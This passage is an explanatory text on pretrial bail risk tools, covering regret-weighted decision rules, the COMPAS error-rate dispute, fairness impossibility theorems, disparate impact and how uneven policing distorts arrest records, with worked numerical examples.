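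Regret works less simply. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 tended to help the printout, but the effect weakened at higher levels. The formulas above show why. Let *p*₀ be a person's chance of rearrest after release and *p*₁ the chance after cash bail. Under these costs, cash bail is the better decision only if

*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁ > (*c* + *r* × (1 − *k*)) / (1 + *r*).

The left side measures what cash bail achieves. With *k* = 0.5, it is 35 per cent for Marcus and 20 per cent for Daniel. The right side is the bar that this figure has to clear:

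| Cost of a cash bail order (*c*) | No regret | Regret of 0.4 | Regret of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 71% | 65% |

When the decision rule assigns a small loss to cash bail, adding regret raises the threshold for imposing it and protects people from needless orders. When the assigned loss is large, adding regret lowers the threshold, because the only people near it are those for whom cash bail would probably prevent a rearrest, and for them most of the regret comes from release. Adding regret to be kinder to defendants can therefore lead to more cash bail. A county that wants to penalise only needless cash bail should drop the regret for release.

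If *k* is zero, *p*₁ drops out and only the risk after release matters, so Daniel and Marcus get the same decision. Courts use ordinary risk scores this way. In effect, they treat a rearrest after cash bail as harmless, so cash bail succeeds by definition.

To see what difference this makes, Imai and colleagues searched for the best simple rule at each set of costs, with at most two yes-or-no questions in a row. For missed court dates with a regret of 0.1, the best rule used much less cash bail once missed dates after cash bail counted. As the costs assigned to cash bail and regret rose, the results of these rules also worsened less than those of the judges' decisions. That is to be expected, because the search picks a new rule for every set of costs while the judges' decisions stay the same.

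### What regret adds when there are two options

With two decisions, regret can express nothing that an ordinary table of costs can't. Koch and Imai prove that every additive utility then has an equivalent that depends only on the decision and what followed it. For the numbers above, the equivalent is:

| | No rearrest | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +0.4 | −1 |
| Cash bail | 0 | −0.7 |

Marcus scores −0.16 if released and −0.07 on cash bail. The gap of 0.09 equals the earlier gap of 9 points per 100 people, but the regret of 0.4 for needless cash bail is now a bonus of 0.4 for a release that goes well. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equivalent. So in the Utah analysis, regret explains where the losses come from, and the advance over a risk score is that the analysis accounts for what happens after cash bail.

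Regret can matter when a judge has three or more options. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release someone, order supervision such as an electronic monitor, or detain them. If the analysis counts regret, detaining a person is worse when supervision would have been enough. The comparison between detention and release then depends on what would have happened under supervision, which an ordinary table of losses leaves out. A full analysis of Utah's four possible orders could use regret, but it would require a stronger assumption.

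### What the researchers had to assume

When judges choose between two decisions, comparing those who see the printout with those who don't requires only that the printout was randomised. With three or more, randomisation is usually not enough to compare them by regret, because the data don't contain enough information about the options the judge turned down. Estimating how the matrix would do on its own, or searching for a better rule, requires a stronger assumption even with two decisions, which is that researchers know every fact that both influenced the judge's decision and predicts rearrest.

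Utah is a good place to make that assumption because the judges worked from files that the researchers obtained. The most important document was the arresting officer's sworn account, a paragraph or two of free text. To include it, Imai and colleagues had an open language model repeat each account word for word and recorded the model's internal numbers as it did so. They then trained another network to compress those numbers into a short summary for predicting the judge's decision and whether the defendant was later rearrested.

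The summary may leave out something that influenced a judge, such as a hint in the officer's wording that the accused and the victim live together. A judge could also search online for the person's criminal history, and the results of those searches aren't in the list of facts in the researchers' model. If judges set cash bail because of something bad they found in a search, the analysis will make cash bail look less useful than it is.

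The weights given to these harms are also only illustrations. Imai and colleagues leave the real values to policy makers and say that finding them will take careful work. At the top of their range, a cash bail order is as bad as a rearrest, but some people would consider it worse. The rearrests include minor offences, and the median respondent to Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought a month in jail as bad as a serious assault. Someone who can't pay cash bail stays in jail, which could easily be worse than the shoplifting it prevents.

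The hardest problem is that the analysis treats everyone with a cash bail order alike, whether they paid or stayed in jail. Steging and Zbiegień had to separate the two groups in their Pennsylvania data. Of the people who hadn't paid in full, 99.3 per cent appeared in court, but most of them were in jail, so the figure shows little about whether they would have appeared on their own.

Suppose a judge sets cash bail for 100 people with the same record. Fifty pay, and the police rearrest 20 of them, the same number as if the judge had released them without bail. The other 50 stay in jail for most of the case, and the police rearrest only five. Cash bail cuts the rearrest rate across the 100 from 40 to 25 per cent, and a triage score based on their records would assign each person that 15-point reduction. But the whole reduction comes from jailing the 50 who can't pay. The PSA's nine factors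 don't include ability to pay, so a rule that used them to recommend cash bail for all 100 would in effect recommend jail for those 50.

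## Calibration and equal error rates

The PSA does not use race or ability to pay, but its flags and errors can still affect one race more often than another. Most of the debate about whether this is unfair has been about another tool, COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant).

### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. One was an 18-year-old Black woman who, with a friend, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. The other was a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted $86 worth of tools and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery. COMPAS scored her risk at 8 out of 10 and his at 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into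 a warehouse.

Two cases are too few to judge a tool, so ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in the county in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 scored before trial and searched public records for new arrests. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters counted medium and high scores as a flag.

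COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested within two years, or 45 per cent, compared with 349 of the 1,488 such white defendants, or 23 per cent. It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, failing to flag 48 per cent of those who were rearrested, compared with 28 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested.

Northpointe's researchers replied that a flag indicated a similar chance of rearrest for both races. The police rearrested 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that the rates for the two races were also similar within each band of scores. The police rearrested 35 per cent of Black and 29 per cent of white defendants in the low band, 56 and 53 per cent in the medium band, and 75 and 73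 per cent in the high band.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica's method. They pointed out that Northpointe had designed the score for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair complaint, but Broward County did use the score before trial, so its effects on defendants there still matter. They also objected to merging the medium and high bands, but that choice does not explain the gap, because when ProPublica flagged only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Their criticism of the statistics is stronger. The reporters had treated a result just short of the usual standard of significance as evidence that the score worked differently by race, even though their sample had over 10,000 people.

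Nobody in this exchange noticed a mistake in ProPublica's data. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica's reporters said they had kept only people with two years of records, to compare like with like. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had applied this rule only to people who had not been rearrested, and had kept 998 rearrested people with less than two years of records. Removing these people lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45 to 36 per cent.

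| | Black defendants, original data | White defendants, original data | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (any rearrest in two years) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| Precision of a flag | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |

The correction could not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest. The rates of missed cases barely changed. So ProPublica's main finding still holds, but a COMPAS flag is less reliable than either side had thought.

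### Four criteria

Both sides had their sums right, but they were testing different things:

- **Calibration within groups**: people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to.
- **Equal precision**: flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group.
- **Equal false positive rates**: among people who would not have the outcome, the tool flags the same share of each group.
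- **Equal false negative rates**: among people who would have the outcome, the tool misses the same share of each group.

Northpointe relied on equal precision, Flores and colleagues on calibration, and ProPublica on the two error rates.

A score can be calibrated for two groups and still have different precision for each. Suppose a county flags everyone whose score indicates a risk of 50 or 90 per cent. If one group's flagged people are split evenly between the two scores, the precision for that group is 70 per cent. If three-quarters of another group's flagged people have the lower score, the precision for that group is 60 per cent, even though each score indicates the same risk in both groups. A similar effect probably explains the gap in Broward County's low band, since white defendants' scores clustered towards the bottom of the scale and Black defendants' scores did not.

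### Why a flag can't meet them all

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in false positive rates follows from equal precision when base rates differ. Let π again be a group's base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the tool flags, and *q* the false positive rate. Then

*q* = *s* × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision.

This is the formula for the odds that a flag is right, rearranged, and it can be proved by counting. The flagged true cases make up *s*π of the group. Precision determines the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, so at 60 per cent precision there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. Multiplying *s*π by this ratio gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing the result by 1 − π, the share of the group who would not have the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

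In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 40 and 20 per cent. In both groups, the flag has 60 per cent precision and catches 60 per cent of the true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police would rearrest | 400 | 200 |
| of whom flagged | 240 | 120 |
| People the police would not rearrest | 600 | 800 |
| of whom flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
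| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| **False positive rate** | **27%** | **10%** |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. Group A has more true cases, so it has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and those wrong flags fall on fewer harmless people.

The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If its precision had been 63 per cent for white defendants and it had caught 72 per cent of true cases, as it did for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

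A county could lower group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent and keep precision at 60 per cent, but only by flagging 150 people in that group. It would then flag 90 of the 400 true cases instead of 240. Chouldechova calculated that doing this in Broward County would mean failing to flag about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28 per cent.

The county could instead equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If the flag catches 60 per cent of true cases and has a 20 per cent false positive rate in each group, its likelihood ratio is 3 in both. It is then right 67 per cent of the time in group A but only 43 per cent in group B, because true cases are less common in group B.

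### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. Their three conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who would have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who would not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

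The two groups of 1,000 show why. Let *x* be the average score of people the police would not rearrest and *y* the average score of those they would, with both averages the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people in it whom the police would rearrest:

Group A: 600*x* + 400*y* = 400, so *y* = 1 − 1.5*x*

Group B: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so *y* = 1 − 4*x*

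Both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning the score identifies every future arrest and raises no false alarms. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish who is riskier.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. These results hold however the score is produced, so they apply equally to a judge who estimates risks without a tool, though the judge's error rates are harder to check. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Stewart and colleagues proved in 2024 that equal error rates are incompatible even with a weaker form of calibration.

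### What each criterion does for a bail court

Calibration lets a judge read a score the same way for everyone. If a score of 6 meant a 40 per cent risk for white defendants and a 25 per cent risk for Black defendants, a judge who didn't know this would jail Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants. If the judge did know, they would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

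In Broward County, the same COMPAS score also meant a lower risk for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that the police rearrested fewer than half of the women with a score of 7, but more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a 7 were about as likely to be rearrested as men with a 5. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. The PSA leaves out sex, so a county that uses it should check for the same problem.

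Error rates show who bears the mistakes. Chouldechova worked out what happens when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If every flag adds 30 days in jail, people who would have stayed out of trouble spend an average of 8 extra days in jail in group A and 3 in group B, even though the flag is equally precise for both groups. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false positive rates matter most when the decision is detention, while calibration matters most for a score that a professional reads and acts on. Both concerns apply in a bail court, because a judge reads the score and may then send someone to jail.

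Where a flag brings only court reminders, the people the tool misses may matter more.

ProPublica found that 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk. This figure does not measure how many of them were jailed, because judges could ignore the score and some defendants could pay bail. To measure mistaken detention, a county would need error rates for the judges' decisions, which are hard to get because of the selective labels problem.

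### How false positive rates mislead

A group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the court treats them. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. For example, suppose the police arrest 1,000 more people from group A for drug possession. All are low risk, so the tool flags none of them, and 960 would not be rearrested. The number of wrong flags stays at 160, but the number of people who would not be rearrested rises from 600 to 1,560, so the false positive rate falls from 27 to 10 per cent. It now matches group B's, though nobody's treatment has improved and 1,000 more people have an arrest record.

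If a county detains everyone above the same level of risk, the group with more high-risk people will usually have a higher false positive rate. A higher rate could also mean that the county detains members of that group at a lower level of risk, which would be discrimination. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Equalising error rates means treating people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of a violent rearrest for defendants in Broward County and assumed that the right cut-off for detention was 25 per cent. The best way to equalise false positive rates was to use cut-offs of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two figures, but the paper's explanation fits only this order.) Under these cut-offs, a court would detain a white defendant with a 20 per cent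 risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk.

A county could also equalise the false positive rates by making its predictions worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, fewer of them scored above the 25 per cent cut-off. The rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, hardly better than chance. By then, which Black defendants stayed in jail depended mostly on luck rather than risk.

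These are good reasons not to require equal false positive rates, but the rates are still useful. A large gap is a reason for a county to review its cut-offs and whom its police arrest, and it shows how the burden of mistakes is divided between groups, whatever the cause.

### How calibration misleads

Calibration can hide discrimination, because a calibrated score can still leave out facts that would help some people. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode may have calibrated scores and still turn away reliable Black borrowers who live in poor areas.

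The same trick would work in a bail court that detains everyone with a risk above 25 per cent. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 defendants, some with a 10 per cent risk and the rest with a 50 per cent risk.

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Defendants with a 50% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Average risk | 30% | 18% |
| Detained if the score uses individual records | 500 | 200 |
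| Detained if the score uses only the neighbourhood | 1,000 | 0 |

The neighbourhood score is calibrated, since 30 per cent of people with a score of 30 would be arrested again, and 18 per cent of people with a score of 18. But by using it, the county jails 500 low-risk people in one neighbourhood and releases 200 high-risk people in the other. If the two neighbourhoods are mostly of different races, the county has discriminated without mentioning race. It could also do this by accident if it left out a fact that would have separated low-risk from high-risk people.

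Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement, and a county also needs to know whether the tool uses the available facts well. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everybody. That is a reasonable starting point, but a single cut-off assumes that jail harms everyone equally. They acknowledge that different harms could justify different cut-offs.

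### Is the conflict as hard in practice?

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few people would object to a difference of one point. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can meet the conflicting criteria at once if each is slightly relaxed. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the practical conflict was often smaller than the theorems imply.

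How much relaxing the criteria helps depends on the gap in base rates. In the two groups of 1,000, Chouldechova's identity allows these combinations:

| Precision (A / B) | True cases caught (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 26.7% / 10.0% |
| 65% / 55% | 60% / 60% | 21.5% / 12.3% |
| 65% / 55% | 55% / 65% | 19.7% / 13.3% |

Allowing the two groups to differ by 10 points in both precision and the share of true cases caught cuts the gap in their false positive rates from about 17 points to 6. Some people would accept three moderate differences in place of one large one. But base rates of 40 and 20 per cent are so far apart that even these allowances don't remove the gap.

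Equalising error rates usually takes a separate cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and a calibrated score. No single cut-off equalised the groups' error rates, but separate cut-offs could. Setting separate cut-offs by race means openly treating people differently because of their race.

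Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising the total cost of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. This is easier to achieve than exact equality, but it is the wrong constraint if the concern is needless jail, because it does not limit the gap in false positive rates. In the worked example, the false negative rates are exactly equal, yet harmless people in group A are flagged at more than twice the rate of those in group B.

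Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the size of the conflict for a score that is calibrated overall. They take a weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the two differences in average score that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to remove. They prove that this sum equals the score's average squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. In the example, group A makes up 67 per cent of the people the police would rearrest and 43 per cent of the others, so the measure is 24 percentage points.

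If a county redesigns its tool without making it more accurate, it can therefore only move unfairness from one criterion to another. Making the tool less accurate increases total unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin found on standard test datasets that many fairness adjustments mostly swapped one kind of unfairness for another. The total can be misleading, though, because unfairness against a group on one measure can cancel unfairness in its favour on another.

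The result gives a county a reason to want better predictions, but with pretrial tools as weak as they are, it promises little soon.

The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people may behave differently if the penalty changes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models an institution that first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups behave alike. Precision then becomes equal too, because the base rates are equal. However, two people with the same flag may face different penalties because they belong to different groups.

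In a bail court, this might mean setting higher bail for flagged defendants of one race than of another. It would also depend on defendants responding to the amount at stake, and in Philadelphia small amounts of cash bail seemed to make no difference.

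## Disparate impact and biased records

In the example with two groups of 1,000, the tool flags 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. It does not use race, and its flags are equally precise for both groups. But a county that jails everyone with a flag will jail 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. This is called disparate impact, which means that a rule that does not mention race falls more heavily on one racial group.

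Unequal treatment means using race to decide, for instance by jailing Black defendants at a lower risk level than white defendants, or choosing a neutral-looking rule in order to hurt one group. Unequal error rates are differences between groups among people who would have the same outcome. The tool flags group A 20 percentage points more often overall, 17 points more often among harmless people, and no more often among people the police would rearrest.

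American law allows some disparities. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which shut out most of its Black workers. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal regardless of the company's intent, because a diploma had little to do with the job. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the disparity would have been legal if the job had required a diploma. Later decisions added that even a useful requirement is illegal if the employer could reasonably reach the same goal with a smaller disparity.

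*Griggs* applied an employment statute. The Constitution offers less protection because it forbids only purposeful discrimination, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) explain in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court upheld Georgia's death penalty despite statistics showing large racial disparities, because the statistics did not prove that anyone in McCleskey's case had meant to discriminate. Arnold and colleagues thought in 2022 that the disparate impact standard might also cover state courts that receive federal money. Even where it doesn't, a county can ask the same two questions about a bail rule: whether differences in risk justify the gap, and whether another rule would protect the public as well with a smaller gap.

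### The price of equal detention rates

The most direct way to remove a gap is to jail the same share of each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) calculated the loss from doing this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They score a rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a cost *c* for each person it detains. The cost is measured in violent crimes, so *c* = 0.25 means that four detentions are as bad as one violent crime. Detaining someone whose risk is *p* is worth *p* − *c*, so the best rule detains everyone with a risk of at least *c*, whatever their race. This is the familiar threshold formula applied to a whole court.

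Equal detention rates usually require a different risk threshold for each race. Suppose a county has 500 defendants from each of two racial groups and detains everyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of committing a violent crime, which is 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second. To detain 150 from each, it must release the 50 least risky detainees in the first group, whose average risk is perhaps 28 per cent, and detain 50 more people in the second group, whose average risk is 20 per cent. The county still detains 300 people, but it can expect four more violent crimes, because the 50 people it releases would commit 14 and detaining the other 50 would prevent only 10.

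Applying the same risk threshold to two groups can produce different detention rates even if the groups have the same average risk. If everyone in one group has a 20 per cent risk, and the other group is split evenly between 5 and 35 per cent, a court that detains everyone above 25 per cent will detain nobody from the first group and half of the second.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss using 3,377 people from the Broward County data. They built a model of violent rearrest within two years that did not use race. It predicted slightly better than COMPAS (AUC 0.75 against 0.73), and adding race did not improve it. Each rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had scored 5 or higher.

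With one threshold for everyone, the county would detain 40 per cent of Black and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants the police did not rearrest for violence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black and 14 per cent of white defendants. The table shows what the county would give up to remove these gaps.

| Rule | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released people |
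|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The 9 per cent increase is relative to the violent crime expected under a single threshold. If 60 of the 700 people released from every 1,000 would commit a violent crime under that threshold, equal detention rates would raise the number by five or six. The county would also jail about 51 lower-risk people in place of 51 higher-risk ones.

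### What the price depends on

The calculation treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that jailing a mother who is her children's only carer may do more harm than jailing someone without children. If jail does more harm on average to one group, the best rule by their measure could use different thresholds for different groups. They call the measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects, such as what happens to a neighbourhood when many of its residents are in jail.

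The measure also counts two years of violence as prevented by detention, although few people wait two years for trial. A few months of detention could prevent only part of that violence, so the true loss from equal detention rates is probably smaller than the table shows.

The choice of 30 per cent matters too. Someone who thinks jail is nearly as bad as respondents to Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought it was would set *c* so high that the county would detain hardly anyone. The racial gap, in percentage points, would then be small, and so would the loss from closing it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold as one way to reduce wrongful detention for every race while still treating equal risks alike. They also suggest replacing jail with supervision, so that mistakes do less harm.

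Separate thresholds would also face a legal problem. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, to a rule that releases a Black defendant and jails an equally risky white one. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates, which could have pushed counties towards separate thresholds, but that requirement never became law. In the 2023 version of their critique, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors recommend that policy makers decide which consequences they care about and weigh them directly instead of imposing a formula. A county that thinks racial gaps in jail are harmful in themselves could weigh that harm too, and might then accept some extra crime to reduce the gaps.

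### Comparing people with the same potential

Between 2008 and 2013, judges in New York City released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. That gap might reflect a difference in risk, but to find out, a researcher needs to know what detained people would have done if released. Comparing only people with the same charge and criminal record isn't a good solution, because if past discrimination gave Black defendants longer records, the comparison treats the effects of that discrimination as a legitimate reason for jail.

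Arnold and colleagues instead compare people with the same potential for misconduct, which here means that they would miss court or be rearrested if released. Nobody can identify these people one by one, but the method needs only group totals, as in this invented court:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 820 | 750 |
| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 280 | 330 |
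| Would miss court or be rearrested if all were released | 400 | 500 |
| **Release rate of people with misconduct potential** | 280 / 400 = 70% | 330 / 500 = 66% |
| **Release rate of everyone else** | 540 / 600 = 90% | 420 / 500 = 84% |

The court's records contain the first three rows, but the fourth has to be estimated. Arnold and colleagues estimate it separately for each race by extending the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody, a method Angelova and colleagues also use. For New York, the estimated average risk was about 35 per cent for white defendants and 44 per cent for Black defendants, each give or take 3 percentage points.

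In the invented court, release rates for the two races differ by 4 points among people with misconduct potential and by 6 points among the rest. Of all defendants, 45 per cent have that potential, so the average gap is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6, or about 5 points. Different levels of risk between the races account for the other 2 points of the overall 7-point gap.

In the real data, which cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point racial gap in release rates remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. By the most cautious estimate, 87 per cent of judges had such a gap. It was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. The results of a further model suggest both racial bias and reliance on real differences in average risk. In a simulation, release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges cut the average gap by 36 per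 cent, though a court using such quotas would be openly deciding by race.

This measure conflicts with the single threshold. Applied to the flags in groups A and B, it gives 0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 0, or about 12 of the 20 points, even though a flag means the same risk in both groups. The impossibility theorems make some such gap almost unavoidable when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare people who look equally risky on the evidence, while Arnold and colleagues compare people who would behave the same way, which a judge can't see. So a gap of 4.2 points doesn't prove that judges misused the evidence. Arnold and colleagues think that winning a disparate impact case would probably require such a gap, but that the gap might not be enough.

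### Arrests in place of crimes

Both measures rely on official records, which the police help to create. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people awaiting trial, 200 of whom sell drugs in that time. The police catch half the sellers in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. A tool trained on the records would estimate the risk at 10 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated against later arrests, even though people in both neighbourhoods sold drugs at the same rate.

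Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias, and they think it is worst for minor offences, such as drug use, where police have the most choice about whom to arrest. Violent crime seems less affected. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial mix of people arrested for violence matched the mix in victims' reports and in surveys that ask people about their own offending. That is a good reason to predict violence instead of any new arrest, which uneven policing distorts more. But violent rearrest is rare, so tools predict it badly and most violence flags are wrong.

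The New York estimates have the same weakness, because misconduct there includes any rearrest. If heavier policing raised the measured risk of Black defendants, some of the 2.6 points that the method attributes to risk would be due to policing. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their measure takes as given any earlier discrimination, in policing and elsewhere.

### A record as an input

Uneven policing also affects the facts that go into a score. Luke, another invented 22-year-old, shoplifted twice and got into a fight outside a bar, just as Daniel did. But few police patrol Luke's neighbourhood, and nobody caught him until the fight, so he has no conviction, no pending charge and no missed court date.

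| | Daniel | Luke |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-court score | 4 | 1 |
| New criminal activity score | 5 | 2 |
| Violence points | 4 (flag) | 2 (no flag) |
| Dane County matrix | Cash bail | Signature bond |

If the police keep patrolling Daniel's neighbourhood more heavily, the PSA may correctly predict that he is more likely to be rearrested, but a higher chance of rearrest does not make him more dangerous.

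The PSA counts convictions and pending charges but not past arrests that did not lead to conviction, which removes some of the effect of policing. But convictions depend partly on earlier bail decisions. In Philadelphia and Miami, detention raised a borderline defendant's chance of conviction by 14 percentage points. If that effect and New York's 4.2-point gap existed in the same city, judges would detain about 42 more of every 1,000 Black defendants than of every 1,000 white defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. About six of those 42 would be convicted who would otherwise not have been. A first conviction would add points to a defendant's next PSA score.

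### The surveillance ceiling

Pollanen argues that uneven policing also limits how accurate a flag can be. The theorem applies to tools that count markers, such as earlier convictions, and flag anyone who has enough of them. Pollanen assumes that two groups have the same base rate of violence, and that markers are equally common among people in each group who would be violent. Among people who would not be violent, markers are more common in the heavily policed group. The theorem also assumes that having one marker doesn't make another more likely.

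The disadvantage then grows with every marker the tool requires for a flag. Suppose 15 per cent of harmless people in the less policed group have any given marker, and 35 per cent in the heavily policed group. A tool that requires one marker wrongly flags 2.3 times as large a share of the heavily policed group. If it requires two markers, the shares are 2.3 and 12.3 per cent, a ratio of more than five. If it requires three, the ratio is nearly 13. The tool flags the same share of violent people in both groups, so its likelihood ratio, and therefore its precision, is lower in the heavily policed group. Pollanen calls this limit the surveillance ceiling.

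Pollanen's own illustration uses ten markers that tend to occur together, and a base rate of 3 per cent:

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people with a given marker | 15% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Violent people flagged | 62% | 62% |
| Likelihood ratio | 57 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

These numbers exaggerate the effect, since no pretrial tool comes near a likelihood ratio of 57. The assumption about violent people is also doubtful, because police who write up more harmless people in a neighbourhood will probably write up more violent ones too. When Pollanen made markers 10 per cent more common among violent people in the heavily policed group, the gap in precision narrowed only from about six-fold to five-fold. A larger increase in markers would narrow it further.

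As a check, Pollanen compared COMPAS violence scores by race in Broward County. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate. This fits the theorem, but the theorem assumes equal base rates, and unequal ones can also produce such a gap. As another rough check, ProPublica's figures for any rearrest give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, which is the direction Pollanen predicts. However, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants, and flagging more people usually lowers this ratio regardless of what the police do. The flag was slightly more precise for Black defendants because the police rearrested them more often. Arrest records can't show whether they also committed more crime.

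### Whether any prediction can escape the past

Mayson goes further in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), arguing that any method of prediction will carry past inequality forward in a racially unequal society, because all prediction uses the past to guess the future. If the records overstate crime by Black people, predictions will repeat that distortion, but even accurate records will reproduce inequality where poverty or segregation has led to more crime. She therefore thinks that removing suspect inputs or adjusting the algorithm addresses the problem only superficially.

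Mayson doesn't conclude that courts should go back to unaided judges, because a judge who guesses who is dangerous is also predicting from the past. A New York judge, for example, gives weight to both the charge and the criminal record. She would instead change how the state responds to risk. If officials can't measure some kind of risk without racial distortion, it should not justify coercion. If they can, they should respond with support instead of restraint when possible. A mistaken high score does much less damage if it leads to a ride to court than if it leads to detention.

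Judges use the same records, but that doesn't show that records affect judges as much as they affect tools. When Arnold and colleagues compared people with similar charges and criminal histories, the judges' gap of 4.2 points shrank by only 0.7, so most of it came from something other than those recorded facts. The gap in a tool that leaves out race must come entirely from its inputs. A judge can also discount an old drug conviction from a heavily policed street, while the PSA gives it the same points wherever the police made the arrest. But the judge may not do so, or may not do it equally for everyone.

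### The PSA by race, and changing the inputs

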